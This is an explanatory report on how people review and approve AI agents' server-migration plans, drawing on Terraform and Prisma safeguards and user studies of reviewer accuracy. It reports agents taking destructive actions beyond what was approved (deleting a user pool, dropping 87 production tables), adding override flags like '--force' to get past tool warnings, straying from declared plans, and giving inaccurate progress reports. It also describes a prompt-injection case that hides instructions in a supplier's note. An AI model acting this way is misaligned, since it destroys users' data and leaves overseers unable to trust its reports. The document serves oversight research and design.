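Two detailed accounts of agent-assisted server migrations show what careful owners wanted to see before going ahead. One describes the home server's move, and the other, *Using custom AI Agents to Migrate Self-Hosted Services Between Servers*, describes moving a blog, a task board and a dashboard from a small Raspberry Pi computer to a larger server. Each is a single case described by the people who ran it, so the accounts can't establish how many losses such plans prevent.

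The Raspberry Pi's owner had agents survey both machines and then worked through a ten-phase plan with the agent. The owner's additions included steps to create an access key that the dashboard needed and to correct links that still pointed to old addresses. Without those steps, the dashboard would have been broken even if every service had started normally. The owner also replaced fixed waiting times with checks that the databases were ready, and had the agent compare the backup script with the software makers' official instructions, because agents sometimes invent their own backup methods.

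The survey produced exact targets. The larger server already ran three AI services that the migration must not disturb, so the plan named them and their network ports. The owner also counted the posts, drafts, images, task cards and attachments before the move, to compare with the counts afterwards. This comparison would detect a missing image but not a damaged one.

The plan had a go/no-go point before the live addresses moved. Work would stop there unless the services loaded at temporary addresses, the counts matched, someone could create a test post and a test card, and the protected AI services responded. Conditions like these are easier to enforce than a general instruction to check that everything works.

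The undo step changed during the migration. Before the switch, the owner would only have to remove the temporary addresses. Afterwards, the owner would have to send the live addresses back to the old machine and restore its saved network settings. The order of phases 8 and 9 deserved a question, because phase 8 turned the old machine into a development server before phase 9 moved the live addresses to the new one. The owner would have been altering the fallback before its replacement had served any visitors.

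The home server's plan handled this better. For each service, the agent stopped the old copy, backed it up with checksums, restored the backup on the new machine and tested it there. It left the old copy switched off with its data intact, so undoing one service's move didn't affect the rest. The owner also had the agent record its findings under each step, so the plan became a log of the work.

Neither owner put the deletions at the top of the plan, but the Terraform examples make a good case for doing so. Terraform prints its total at the end, after what may be a hundred resources, and a replacement is easy to mistake for an edit. Because Terraform can also export a plan in a format that other programs read, a short script can pull out every deletion and replacement and list them first. For the theatre, with invented figures, the resulting plan might open like this:

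| Part of the plan | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|
| Deletions and overwrites | Step 6 overwrites the empty database on the new server. Step 14 deletes the old server, `i-0a11`. |
| Exact targets | Copy from `i-0a11` to `i-0d44`. Leave the box office's card machine alone. |
| Baseline counts | 48,210 bookings, 9,377 customers, 312 posters, 1 nightly job |
| Go/no-go before cutover | All counts match, a test booking succeeds, and the reminder job has run once. |
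| Undo after cutover | Point the domain back to the old server, then merge any new bookings by hand. |

The prose steps can follow, each with its command and the predicted difference if a tool can compute it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), on agents that run networks and IT systems, proposes a similar bundle for human reviewers. It adds the results of completed checks, a staged rollout, and links to the evidence behind the agent's claims, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.

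OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* (2025), a template for long plans in Codex, calls for exact command lines, the folder to run them in, the expected output, and a backup or other fallback before any destructive step. But it also recommends prose over lists and tables, which helps explain a design but makes it harder to find the one step that deletes something. OpenAI also instructs Codex to keep revising the plan as it works and to resolve ambiguities without asking, so a few hours into a migration the plan may differ from the one a person read.

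## Launch approval and whether the approved plan is what runs

Even after a person carefully reviews and approves a plan, the agent can run something different. Launch approval, which allows a reviewed plan to run, protects the real target only to the extent that the tools restrict execution to that plan. Terraform and a few database tools can do this closely, but usually nothing forces an agent to follow a plan written in prose.

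### What a person has agreed to

People agree to several things while working with an agent, and it is easy to mistake any of them for approval to launch.

Agreeing to a goal is the loosest form of approval. In one session that Tang and colleagues collected, a developer wanted passwordless login on a site that used Amazon Cognito to store user accounts and sign users in. The agent repeatedly edited the Terraform files in ways that made Terraform delete and recreate the "user pool", the directory that holds the accounts. The developer, who had agreed only to the goal of passwordless login, said that this had destroyed existing users' data, and then learned from an error message that the next change would have deleted the pool again.

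Approving a single command is more specific, but a short command can have many effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tests an approval system called CAPER, describes a user who tells an agent to run `make migrate`. That command runs whatever steps the project's files list under "migrate", which in this project included dropping three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it, understandably, since the user had asked for exactly that command.

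Some tools require consent before running a command known to be dangerous. Older versions of Prisma, which lets TypeScript programs read and change databases, block `prisma migrate reset --force` if they detect that an agent is using it to wipe a database. The agent must explain the action to the user, warn that it destroys all data, establish whether the database is for development or production, and ask for consent. The agent itself then sets a variable recording that the user consented, and runs the command again. The software can't verify that the conversation took place, and the check for a production database is reliable only if the agent knows which database it is connected to.

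With a standing permission, nobody looks at individual commands. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on one team who had switched off approvals for their agents because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines held credentials that reached production databases. While debugging, two of the agents ran `DROP TABLE`, which deletes a table and its data, on production systems. Both tables were scratch tables that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the team lost nothing. But the setup had no way to distinguish a scratch table from the customer table before the command ran. The paper offers the story as an illustration and makes no claim about how common such setups are.

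Launch approval applies to one plan and one target. For it to mean much, four conditions have to hold:

- The person sees the plan's effects on the real target, and not only its commands and reasons.
- The approval covers those effects and no others.
- The agent can't change the real target without it.
- If the plan or the target changes, the approval lapses and somebody must give a new one.

By this standard, Grigorev never gave launch approval for the `terraform destroy` that deleted his course platform. He saw a command and an argument for it, and Claude already had the credentials and permission to run it.

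CAPER addresses the condition about effects by running the command in a sandbox and giving the approver, a language model in these tests, a short report of what changed. For `make migrate`, the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. CAPER blocked the command, and the agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script. On a benchmark of risky tasks, the median report was 0.9 kilobytes, roughly a long paragraph and short enough for a person to read, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of what the command did. The change in size was a partly lucky clue, because the hidden steps also ran a command that compacts the database file, and many databases stay the same size on disk when someone drops a table. A report that listed the dropped tables by name would be much safer to rely on.

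### Terraform's saved plans

Terraform can save the computed difference to a file and later carry out only that file. The sequence takes three commands:

```
terraform plan -out tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

The agent can run `terraform plan -out=tfplan`, which saves the plan to a file and changes no infrastructure. The reviewer reads the output of `terraform show tfplan`. HashiCorp explains that `terraform apply tfplan` then makes only the changes listed in the file, even if it runs on a different machine days later. Without a file name, `terraform apply` computes a new plan and asks for a "yes", so the person may be confirming a different plan from the one the team reviewed.

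Terraform applies a saved plan without asking for confirmation, because running the command counts as the decision to proceed. If the agent can run that command, nothing forces it to wait for approval. The team therefore has to keep the credentials for that step away from the agent, for example by storing them in a deployment system that waits for a named person to approve. The team also has to protect the plan file, because it stores passwords and other secret values as plain text even where the configuration marks them as sensitive.

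Terraform rejects a saved plan if the state file has changed since the plan was made. A reply in the HashiCorp forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* describes the check. Every state file has a "lineage", an identifier fixed when the series of files begins, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new version. The saved plan records both, and when somebody applies it, Terraform checks that they match the latest state file. If the theatre's manager approves a plan made from serial 41, and a colleague then enlarges the server, raising the serial to 42, Terraform will refuse the approved plan, even if the colleague's change had nothing to do with it.

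This check might have helped Grigorev. The run he cancelled had started without the old state file, so the new file presumably had a different lineage. If Claude had saved a destroy plan at that stage, the plan would have listed only the duplicates, and Terraform would have refused to apply it after the old state file overwrote the new one. Claude would then have had to make a new plan, and anyone who read it could have seen that it would destroy the course platform's database.

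The check compares state files, so it misses changes that bypass Terraform. If somebody edits a firewall rule on the AWS website after the approval, the serial stays the same. According to IBM's support note *New Feature*, `terraform plan` has reported such changes since version 0.15.4, but the report appears only when someone makes a new plan. A plan also doesn't record what is inside a database. New bookings don't change the state file, so if the manager approves a plan on Wednesday to delete the theatre's old database and it runs on Friday, it also deletes the bookings that arrived in between. Launching soon after approval is a crude remedy, but probably the best one available.

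Getting a new approval is awkward because Terraform can't directly compare an old plan with a new one. A reply in *Showing what has changed on stale plan* suggests printing both as text and comparing the text. But in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)*, a user reports that Terraform wouldn't display a plan once the run had started, and suspects that a newer version of Terraform might. Saving the printed text when the reviewer approves the plan avoids this problem and leaves a record of what they read.

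### How one request became 87 dropped tables

Many database tools offer a flag such as `--force` that skips their warnings. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), a post on Prisma's blog, describes a reported case in which a user asked an agent to add one field to a database and the agent dropped 87 tables. The project's `.env` file, which holds settings such as the database's address and password, pointed to the production database, and the tool didn't check for this. The agent proceeded despite a warning from the tool.

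Madden thinks the design of the tools made this likely. When a warning stops a command running unattended, the error message often names the flag that overrides the warning, and an agent trying to get the command to succeed can add that flag. The flag also doesn't limit what can be destroyed. According to Madden, Prisma's old `--accept-data-loss` meant "whatever this turns out to destroy, fine". It applied to the whole database, although the user's request covered only one field.

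Prisma sells an alternative, and Madden's account of the case is only a few sentences long, so it can't settle how much the tool was to blame. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* traces another loss to wrong credentials, after an agent picked up production ones from a stray `.env` file. The agent's notes in the session transcript show that it treated the command as read-only, so it would have confidently confirmed that the command was safe if asked.

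### Prisma 8 and consent to named losses

Madden's July 2026 post presented Prisma 8, which has no command for wiping a database. A developer describes the tables and fields the application needs in a file called the contract, and Prisma plans the changes needed to make the database match it. In the July version, the flag `-y` accepted only the destructive operations listed in the current plan, such as dropping a particular column. That is far narrower than `--accept-data-loss`, although somebody could still type `-y` without reading the list.

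Prisma's current rule is stricter and requires a separate answer for each data loss, according to *db update*, the reference page for the command that changes development and staging databases directly. If the theatre removes the field for a buyer's name, somebody must write `--delete Booking.buyerName` to delete the data or use `--rename` to keep it under a new name. The general `--confirm` flag doesn't count as an answer. If a `--delete` matches nothing in the plan, the command fails, so an answer left over from an earlier plan can't pass unnoticed.

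Changes to production go through a longer route. According to Prisma's *migration plan*, the command of that name writes no migration until someone has answered the same questions, and with `--yes` it fails instead of assuming the answers. Prisma's *How migrations work* sets out the four classes into which every operation falls:

| Class | What the operation does |
|---|---|
| Additive | Adds something, such as a column |
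| Widening | Changes the structure without losing rows or values |
| Destructive | Can lose rows or values |
| Data | Changes rows and leaves the structure alone |

A reviewer or a script can pick out the destructive operations without understanding the database code. The labels need some caution, however, because authors choose the class themselves when they write an operation in raw SQL, the language of database commands. Prisma also prompts only for destructive operations. If the theatre's agent wrote a step that overwrote every "name on ticket" with "name of buyer", no prompt would appear, because that is a data operation. The classes have also changed over time. Making a field compulsory now counts as widening, but Prisma labelled it destructive in an earlier example.

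Each database has a marker recording which version of the contract it matches, and each migration specifies a starting and a resulting version. Prisma compares the marker with the starting version and does not run the migration if they differ. It also checks individual operations. Before adding a phone column, for example, it confirms that the column does not exist, and afterwards that it exists with the right type.

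The marker identifies a version of the structure, not a particular database. Madden's claim that a wrong `.env` file or connection string will stop the migration is therefore true only when the two databases are at different versions. If staging and production both match version 12, a migration from version 12 can start on either. Teams often keep the two at the same version on purpose, and for them a check on the database's name or address would still be worth adding.

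Prisma prompts the user about data loss when it writes the migration. As with Terraform's saved plan, running the command launches the migration, and `db migrate` runs the destructive operations without a prompt and prints the warning again afterwards. According to Prisma's *db migrate*, the command never generates new operations, so it runs only what is in files that people can review beforehand. But it applies every pending migration, so someone who has approved only one of three needs `--to` to set the version where it stops. Prisma's *Applying a migration* describes a preview, `db migrate --show`, that marks each migration that "will run". Each migration also has a hash, a short code computed from its files that changes if they do. An approver could record this hash, and a deployment system could compare it before launch.

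None of this establishes who gave consent. When an answer is missing, Prisma's error message lists the flags to add, and an agent can add them just as earlier agents could add `--force`. The damage is smaller because the flags name particular fields and tables, and they leave a readable trace in the command. But a harness would still have to stop the agent from adding them itself. Madden concedes that no tool can restrain a program that has the database password, because the program can connect directly and run anything. The only way to ensure that nothing runs without approval is to take the password away.

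### Whether agents carry out the plans they declare

Terraform and Prisma can make a run follow its plan because the same program computes and executes the plan. When the plan is prose, the agent has to turn each sentence into commands as it goes. Oota and colleagues found that agents often strayed from their own plans, and also tested having a program enforce the plan.

The experiments used three models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma 4 26B, on four benchmarks. Two benchmarks contain web-browsing tasks, a third contains 500 real software bugs, and the fourth, ALFWorld, contains 134 household chores in a simulated home described in text. In one condition, the model had no plan. In another, it wrote a plan and passed it to a generic executor, a loop in which the model receives the result of its last action and chooses the next. This is close to what happens when a person approves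 a prose plan in a coding agent. In a third condition, a specialised executor enforced the plan's structure. A program then checked whether the generic executor's runs included the steps declared in the plan.

The study reports that only about 22–45% of runs on household chores, software bugs and one set of web tasks carried out the declared steps in order, although Gemma's result on the bugs was lower. On both the chores and the web tasks, longer plans were less likely to be carried out as declared. For the chores, runs followed 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, 5–21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones, although some models wrote few plans that long.

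Part of this decline is expected because longer plans have more steps to miss. If an agent has a 90% chance of following each step, independently of the others, it follows all of a five-step plan 59% of the time and all of a twenty-step plan 12% of the time. The experiment also capped each run at 24 actions, so some long plans were probably cut off before they finished. A real migration agent would have more time, but it would still have many chances to depart from a twenty-step plan.

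The measure also allows extra actions between the declared steps, a weakness that matters more for approval. An agent that completed every step of the theatre's plan but also emptied a table between steps would pass. So even with a perfect score, an approver couldn't be sure that the agent had done only what the plan described.

It is also hard to define what counts as following a prose plan. Two people judged whether the agent had followed its plan in 100 of the household runs, and they agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. The plans were for tasks like putting two pillows on a sofa. If two careful readers often disagree about whether an agent followed a plan that simple, it is hard to trust a claim that an agent followed the approved plan for a server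 migration.

### Which departures need a new approval

Freezing every step of the approved plan wouldn't work well, because the agent may need to adjust to what it finds. In one of the study's household examples, the plan allowed for the tomato being in the fridge or on the countertop. The agent checked the fridge, then found the tomato on the countertop. If the plan had mentioned only the fridge, an agent forbidden to adjust would have had to stop. Migrations often bring similar surprises. In a trial, the home server's agent found that the new storage device had a modified rsync.

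Oota and colleagues found some support for adjusting the plan during execution. They compared a specialised executor that followed a fixed plan to the end with one that revised the remaining steps after each action. On the household chores, revising raised the success rate for all three models, from 52–56% to 55–66%. On the software bugs, it helped DeepSeek slightly and hurt the other two. Following the plan strictly also did worse than following it loosely on one set of web tasks, where DeepSeek succeeded 37% of the time with the fixed plan and 47% with the generic executor.

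One of the largest gains came from an executor that wrote up to four alternative plans, tried each from a fresh start and kept the best result. It raised DeepSeek's success rate on the chores from 48% to 92%. A migration team could do the same with copies of a server, but it couldn't retry a deletion on a live database this way.

When another model scored the written household plans for quality, its scores barely correlated with whether the agent completed the task (0.18 at most). A human engineer might judge plans better than that model did, but this result is a reason not to put much weight on how sensible a prose plan sounds.

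For a migration, the approval should therefore specify the effects and leave the agent fairly free to choose the method. The theatre's agent can switch to another copying tool, retry a failed download or copy the posters before the database without asking again, provided the same files end up in the same place. It needs a new approval if it wants to delete or overwrite something the plan didn't list, touch another machine, or take a step that makes the agreed undo impossible. For example, if it finds that the new disk is too small and wants to drop bookings from before 2020, it needs a new approval because the theatre agreed to keep 48,210 bookings. This applies even though dropping them may be a sensible fix and arguably still fits the written goal of "move the database".

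## Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

There appears to be no controlled study of engineers reviewing an agent's migration plan, although a small or recent one may exist. The best evidence comes from experiments on related tasks, such as everyday errands, approval requests, web research and short programs. In each experiment, people missed many of the agent's mistakes, often while confident in their judgement.

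### Six errands and three flawed plans

The experiment closest to plan review is by He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 paid participants through the website Prolific and analysed the results of 248, after excluding mainly those who had failed attention checks. Each person had six errands to do with an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which wrote a numbered plan for each errand and then carried it out in a simulation. One group could edit the plans, another supervised the execution, a third did both and a fourth did neither. All participants said whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result.

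Three of the plans were correct and three were flawed. One flawed plan was for a user who wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. It put both transactions under one main step, but the agent could perform only one action per main step, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. In the plan for paying a credit card bill, the user had given only the last five digits of the card number, and there was no step to look up the full number. The plan for booking a television repair ended with a step that matched none of the agent's tools, and in the researchers' example the agent submitted the repair request twice.

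Calibrated trust means trusting a system when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. He et al. rated each plan from 1 to 5. A participant scored 1 for trusting a plan rated 5 or distrusting a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the share of people whose trust matched the plan's quality. The table gives the lowest and highest average among the four groups, and how often the agent succeeded when nobody intervened.

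| Errand | Plan | Calibrated trust in the plan | Success with nobody involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

Participants scored 50% on average, the same as someone who trusted every plan without reading it, who would score 0% on the flawed plans and 100% on the correct ones. In the two groups that couldn't edit plans, 79% to 97% of people trusted each flawed plan and 81% to 97% trusted each correct one, so their trust barely depended on whether the plan was correct.

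According to the researchers, reviewers missed mistakes because the flawed plans looked plausible. They were neatly numbered and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant commented, "The plans look nice, I do not find any space for improvement."

The scores make the participants look somewhat worse than they were. Trusting the credit card plan counted as an error, even though the agent completed that errand in 78% of the runs where nobody intervened. The currency plan is a fairer test because it always failed unless somebody changed it, and 80% to 89% of those who couldn't edit it trusted it. But its flaw was unusual. Both transactions were in the text, and to notice it a reader had to remember from the tutorial that the agent would turn each main step into a single action. Migration plans can fail in a similar way, when the prose is right but the command the agent derives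 from it is wrong.

### When people stepped in

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits helped a little with the currency plan, raising its average rating from 2.0 to 2.3 or 2.4 and its success rate from zero to between 10% and 13%. The right fix was to split the overloaded step in two. The screen had a button for that, but most participants didn't use it on this plan.

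Editing made the correct plans worse. All three started with the top rating of 5 and averaged between 4.3 and 4.8 afterwards. The effect was largest for the alarm errand, where the agent succeeded 89% to 95% of the time with the original plan and 75% to 82% of the time when people could edit it. Across all the errands, participants deleted steps 394 times, added them 183 times and split them 126 times, so they may have removed details that looked redundant but the agent needed.

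The experiment probably exaggerates this harm. Participants had just completed a tutorial on editing plans and earned a small bonus for each good plan, so they may have felt that they ought to change something. An engineer who knows why a step is there has less reason to delete it. Still, a reviewer's correction can introduce errors like any other change, so a team that edits a migration plan should compute the preview again before approving it.

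Supervising the execution helped most with the trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually chose the first itinerary offered, which didn't match the request. Supervisors saw each proposed action before it ran and could accept it, send feedback or specify a different one. The success rate was 22% to 23% with supervision and 3% to 6% without it, so more than three quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong.

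The supervisors had an easier task than the plan reviewers because they could compare a specific itinerary with the dates and places in the request, whereas the plan specified only that the user would select a route. In a migration, such details also often appear late, for example when the agent fills in the name of the database it is about to overwrite.

Human involvement raised the average success rate over the six errands only slightly, from 54% with nobody involved to 56% with people involved in both stages. People fixed some runs that were going badly but also spoiled some that were going well. Participants found the work mentally demanding.

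### What the approval screen shows

Reviewers can't act on information they don't have, and a typical approval prompt contains very little. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much it matters what the approval screen shows. In their leading example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. An attacker has hidden instructions in a supplier's note, and these mislead the agent into copying the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. Several steps later, the agent asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know where the contents came from.

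The researchers assigned each of 80 volunteers to one of four screens. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The simplest screen had a short description of the action, and the next added its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. A third screen also had the user's original restriction and a full chronological log of the agent's steps.

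The fourth screen, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but showed how they were connected. It quoted the restriction at the top, highlighted the relevant earlier steps, and described their combined effect just above the buttons. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The reviewer had to decide whether this broke the rule.

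| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| Restriction and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Linked evidence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

With the linked screen, participants approved fewer than half as many unsafe requests as with the simplest one, but they took twice as long per decision and had a higher workload. They refused 37 more unsafe requests out of 120 and only 7 more legitimate ones, so they weren't simply refusing everything more often.

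Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the evidence that this helps is considerably stronger than the evidence that linking does. With identical facts, people approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests using the log and 29 of 120 using the linked screen. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimate that linking reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. With only 20 people per screen, the experiment can't rule out that linking made no difference.

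In the DataTalks.Club deletion, as in the invoice example, an earlier step had changed what an ordinary-looking command would do, though no attacker was involved. A screen with linked evidence could have shown that a state file from the old computer had just replaced the current one, and that the command would delete everything listed in the replacement. That might well have stopped Grigorev. But the experiment gives some reason for caution, because people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen when the violation depended on a chain of several steps.

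Reviewers who use the linked screen must also trust the software that traces these connections. In a separate test, that software flagged 107 of 120 violations, so some dangerous requests would reach the reviewer without an accurate warning. The volunteers saw only correct statements on their screens. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers notice a wrong one.

Refusals of legitimate requests would matter more in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are unsafe. If 20 requests in 1,000 were unsafe and people behaved as they did with the linked screen, they would stop about 15 of the 20 but also refuse about 139 legitimate requests. Reviewers who learned that nine in ten of their refusals were mistaken would probably start approving more readily.

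*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarizes another experiment, which compared ways of overseeing agents that operate a computer. The choice of method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct them. If that holds for migrations, a team gains more from keeping dangerous steps out of the plan than from relying on a reviewer to fix them.

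### Faster checking and false confidence

A clearer interface can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The studies used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system in which an agent browses the web while the user follows its "trace", a record of its steps with explanations and screenshots.

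In the opening study, participants had the agent run errands and checked the results. One errand was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 final answers were wrong. In six cases the agent hadn't found the price for a child and had estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed. In another errand, a participant believed a log entry that the agent had added three items to a food order, but the basket contained two. An entry such as "all tables copied" in a migration log also deserves suspicion until somebody has looked at the new database.

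The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. People recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The formats were tested on different questions, so the gaps may partly reflect how hard the questions were. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process. It had visited the right kind of website and taken sensible steps, but had got a detail wrong. Someone who approves a migration plan because its phases come in a sensible order is making a similar judgement.

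For the final study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and linked each item to its evidence. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the new interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. Overall accuracy was only slightly higher with the new interface, at 77.1% compared with 72.9%, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

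The small gain of two judgements came from participants no longer rejecting two correct answers. The published averages imply that they caught no more errors, missing 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. Their confidence in the wrong answers they accepted rose from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. The sample is tiny and the interval for that rise almost reaches zero, so the rise is better treated as a warning sign than as a reliable estimate.

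One likely cause is the row of green ticks. The researchers ticked every requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the report was wrong. Migration reports often have a similar checklist. A tick beside "data verified" is useful if a separate program compared the two databases, but may be worse than no tick if it only repeats the agent's report.

Programmers don't seem to be much better at judging the checks that a model writes. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to assess assertions, statements in a program about what must be true when it runs. The programmers judged correct assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with 49%, and were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-English explanations did not help overall. So if an agent writes both a migration and the test meant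 to validate it, a person reading the test may not notice that it checks the wrong thing.

### Automation bias and missing knowledge

The usual explanation for such results is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews decades of research on automation and applies it to agents. It describes two related tendencies, complacency, where people monitor a system less closely when it usually works, and anchoring, where people are more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own.

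Mitchell and colleagues also draw on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more of a job a machine does, the less practice its human operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to take over when the machine fails. An engineer who has approved fifty agent-run migrations and carried out none may be unprepared to take over when one fails.

Anchoring may help explain why missing steps, such as the theatre's reminder job, are hard to notice. Before opening the agent's plan, the theatre's manager could list everything the old server does, then check the plan against that list. This precaution follows from the theory, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

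The experiments also don't prove that automation bias caused the misses. He and colleagues had no group that planned the errands without the agent. Neither they nor Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues told any participants that the same work came from a human colleague. People may have lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong. The cause matters because a reminder to be careful might reduce bias but can't give reviewers knowledge they lack.

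Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, show in the most detail where checking fails. They asked 36 people who knew some Python to build small functions with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a planted defect that passed the automatic checks provided, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 34 of the 43 cases where they didn't, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

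Participants did some checking beyond what the task required in 65 of the 71 cases, but in 23 of those the checking was only general, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in 5 of those they looked at the evidence and didn't realise what it meant.

One task was to add up a member's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. The theatre's counts could miss a mistake in the same way. If the migration attaches every booking to the wrong customer, there will still be 48,210 bookings and 9,377 customers, and the theatre would have to look up a few known bookings to find the mistake.

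These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Most participants were willing to check, which blind trust alone wouldn't explain, but many accepted weak evidence of success. Skill also mattered, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

### How far the results carry to migrations

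Engineers would probably do better than the people in the first two experiments. He and colleagues recruited from the general public, Hossain and colleagues found volunteers through social media, and neither group had any connection with the system they were protecting. A database administrator knows what the production database is called and that a nightly job exists. But the advanced programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study, of whom there were only seven, still left about four in ten of the defects in place, so expertise may not be enough to catch the mistakes.

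Experienced engineers also take shortcuts. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. When reviewing finished work, several developers assumed the agent had followed its plan and took a good plan as a sign of good output. This is risky because agents often depart from their plans. The developers also rarely watched an agent while it worked, although supervision at that stage had helped with the trip to Japan.

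Many of the interviewees had more promising habits, such as drafting plans together with the agent, questioning its choices and breaking large jobs into small pieces that they could test separately. People who work this way presumably understand a plan better than those who receive it finished, although the interviews didn't measure how many mistakes these habits prevented.

Such a review worked well in at least one documented case. In *PACE-SIMS* (2026), an agent planned measurements for a laboratory instrument that analyses the composition of materials. It couldn't generate the program to run them until a person had approved the plan. Over twelve turns of discussion, the plan changed in several important ways. One correction fixed a limit on the movement of the instrument's stage that would have blocked every position the researchers wanted to measure. The plan stated its settings explicitly,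 so this kind of error could be seen. A single success can't show how many errors such reviews miss, but it does show that careful plan review can catch serious ones.

The age of the agents matters less than it may seem, because people also miss mistakes by newer ones. GPT-3.5 is far behind the models that run migrations in late 2026, and a current agent would be unlikely to leave out half of a currency exchange. But when Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used real mistakes by an agent based on GPT-5, a much stronger model, people still missed nearly half of the wrong answers. Better agents make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to spot, and a reviewer who seldom finds any has less reason to look closely.

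The type of mistake is a bigger obstacle to applying these results. Hossain and colleagues tested requests that broke a rule the user had stated, such as "summary totals only". Some migration errors also break a stated rule, such as when an agent touches a machine that the plan excluded, and quoting the rule beside the request should help with those too. Many honest errors break no stated rule, because nobody thought to write one about the reminder job or the new server's modified copying tool. The credit card plan, which lacked a necessary step, is the nearest equivalent in these experiments, and at most 21% of any group judged it correctly.

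The volunteers in these experiments spent about half a minute on a decision with no consequences, while a migration team can spend a day on a plan, compute a preview and ask a colleague. But the team's plan may also cover thousands of servers, which could make mistakes harder to find. The exact percentages from the experiments therefore don't reliably predict how many mistakes a real team would miss. The finding most likely to apply to real teams is that a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of a good review, because that pattern appeared among technology workers and programmers and across different kinds of task.

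A team can get better numbers for its own reviewers by putting a few known faults into plans for a disposable copy of the system and counting how many the reviewers find. The exercise might also improve their reviewing. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, participants aimed more of their checks at something that could be wrong, though they didn't check more often. Practice with the tasks may account for some of the gain.

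## How many approvals to ask for

In experiments on single reviews, people often missed about half of an agent's mistakes, and asking for more approvals won't necessarily help. A migration can run to hundreds of commands, and a harness can request approval for every one. Each request takes some of the reviewer's attention, so someone who has already approved a hundred harmless commands may miss a dangerous one. This approval fatigue also leads some people to turn the requests off, which removes the check on dangerous commands.

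### A model of a reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, puts this argument into a simple model. A program gives each action an agent proposes a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions that score below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of stopping a dangerous action. It depends on ℓ, the number of requests the reviewer has handled so far, and on C, the number the reviewer can handle before tiring:

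r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 requests stops every dangerous action among the first 25, half of those that come as the 50th request, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

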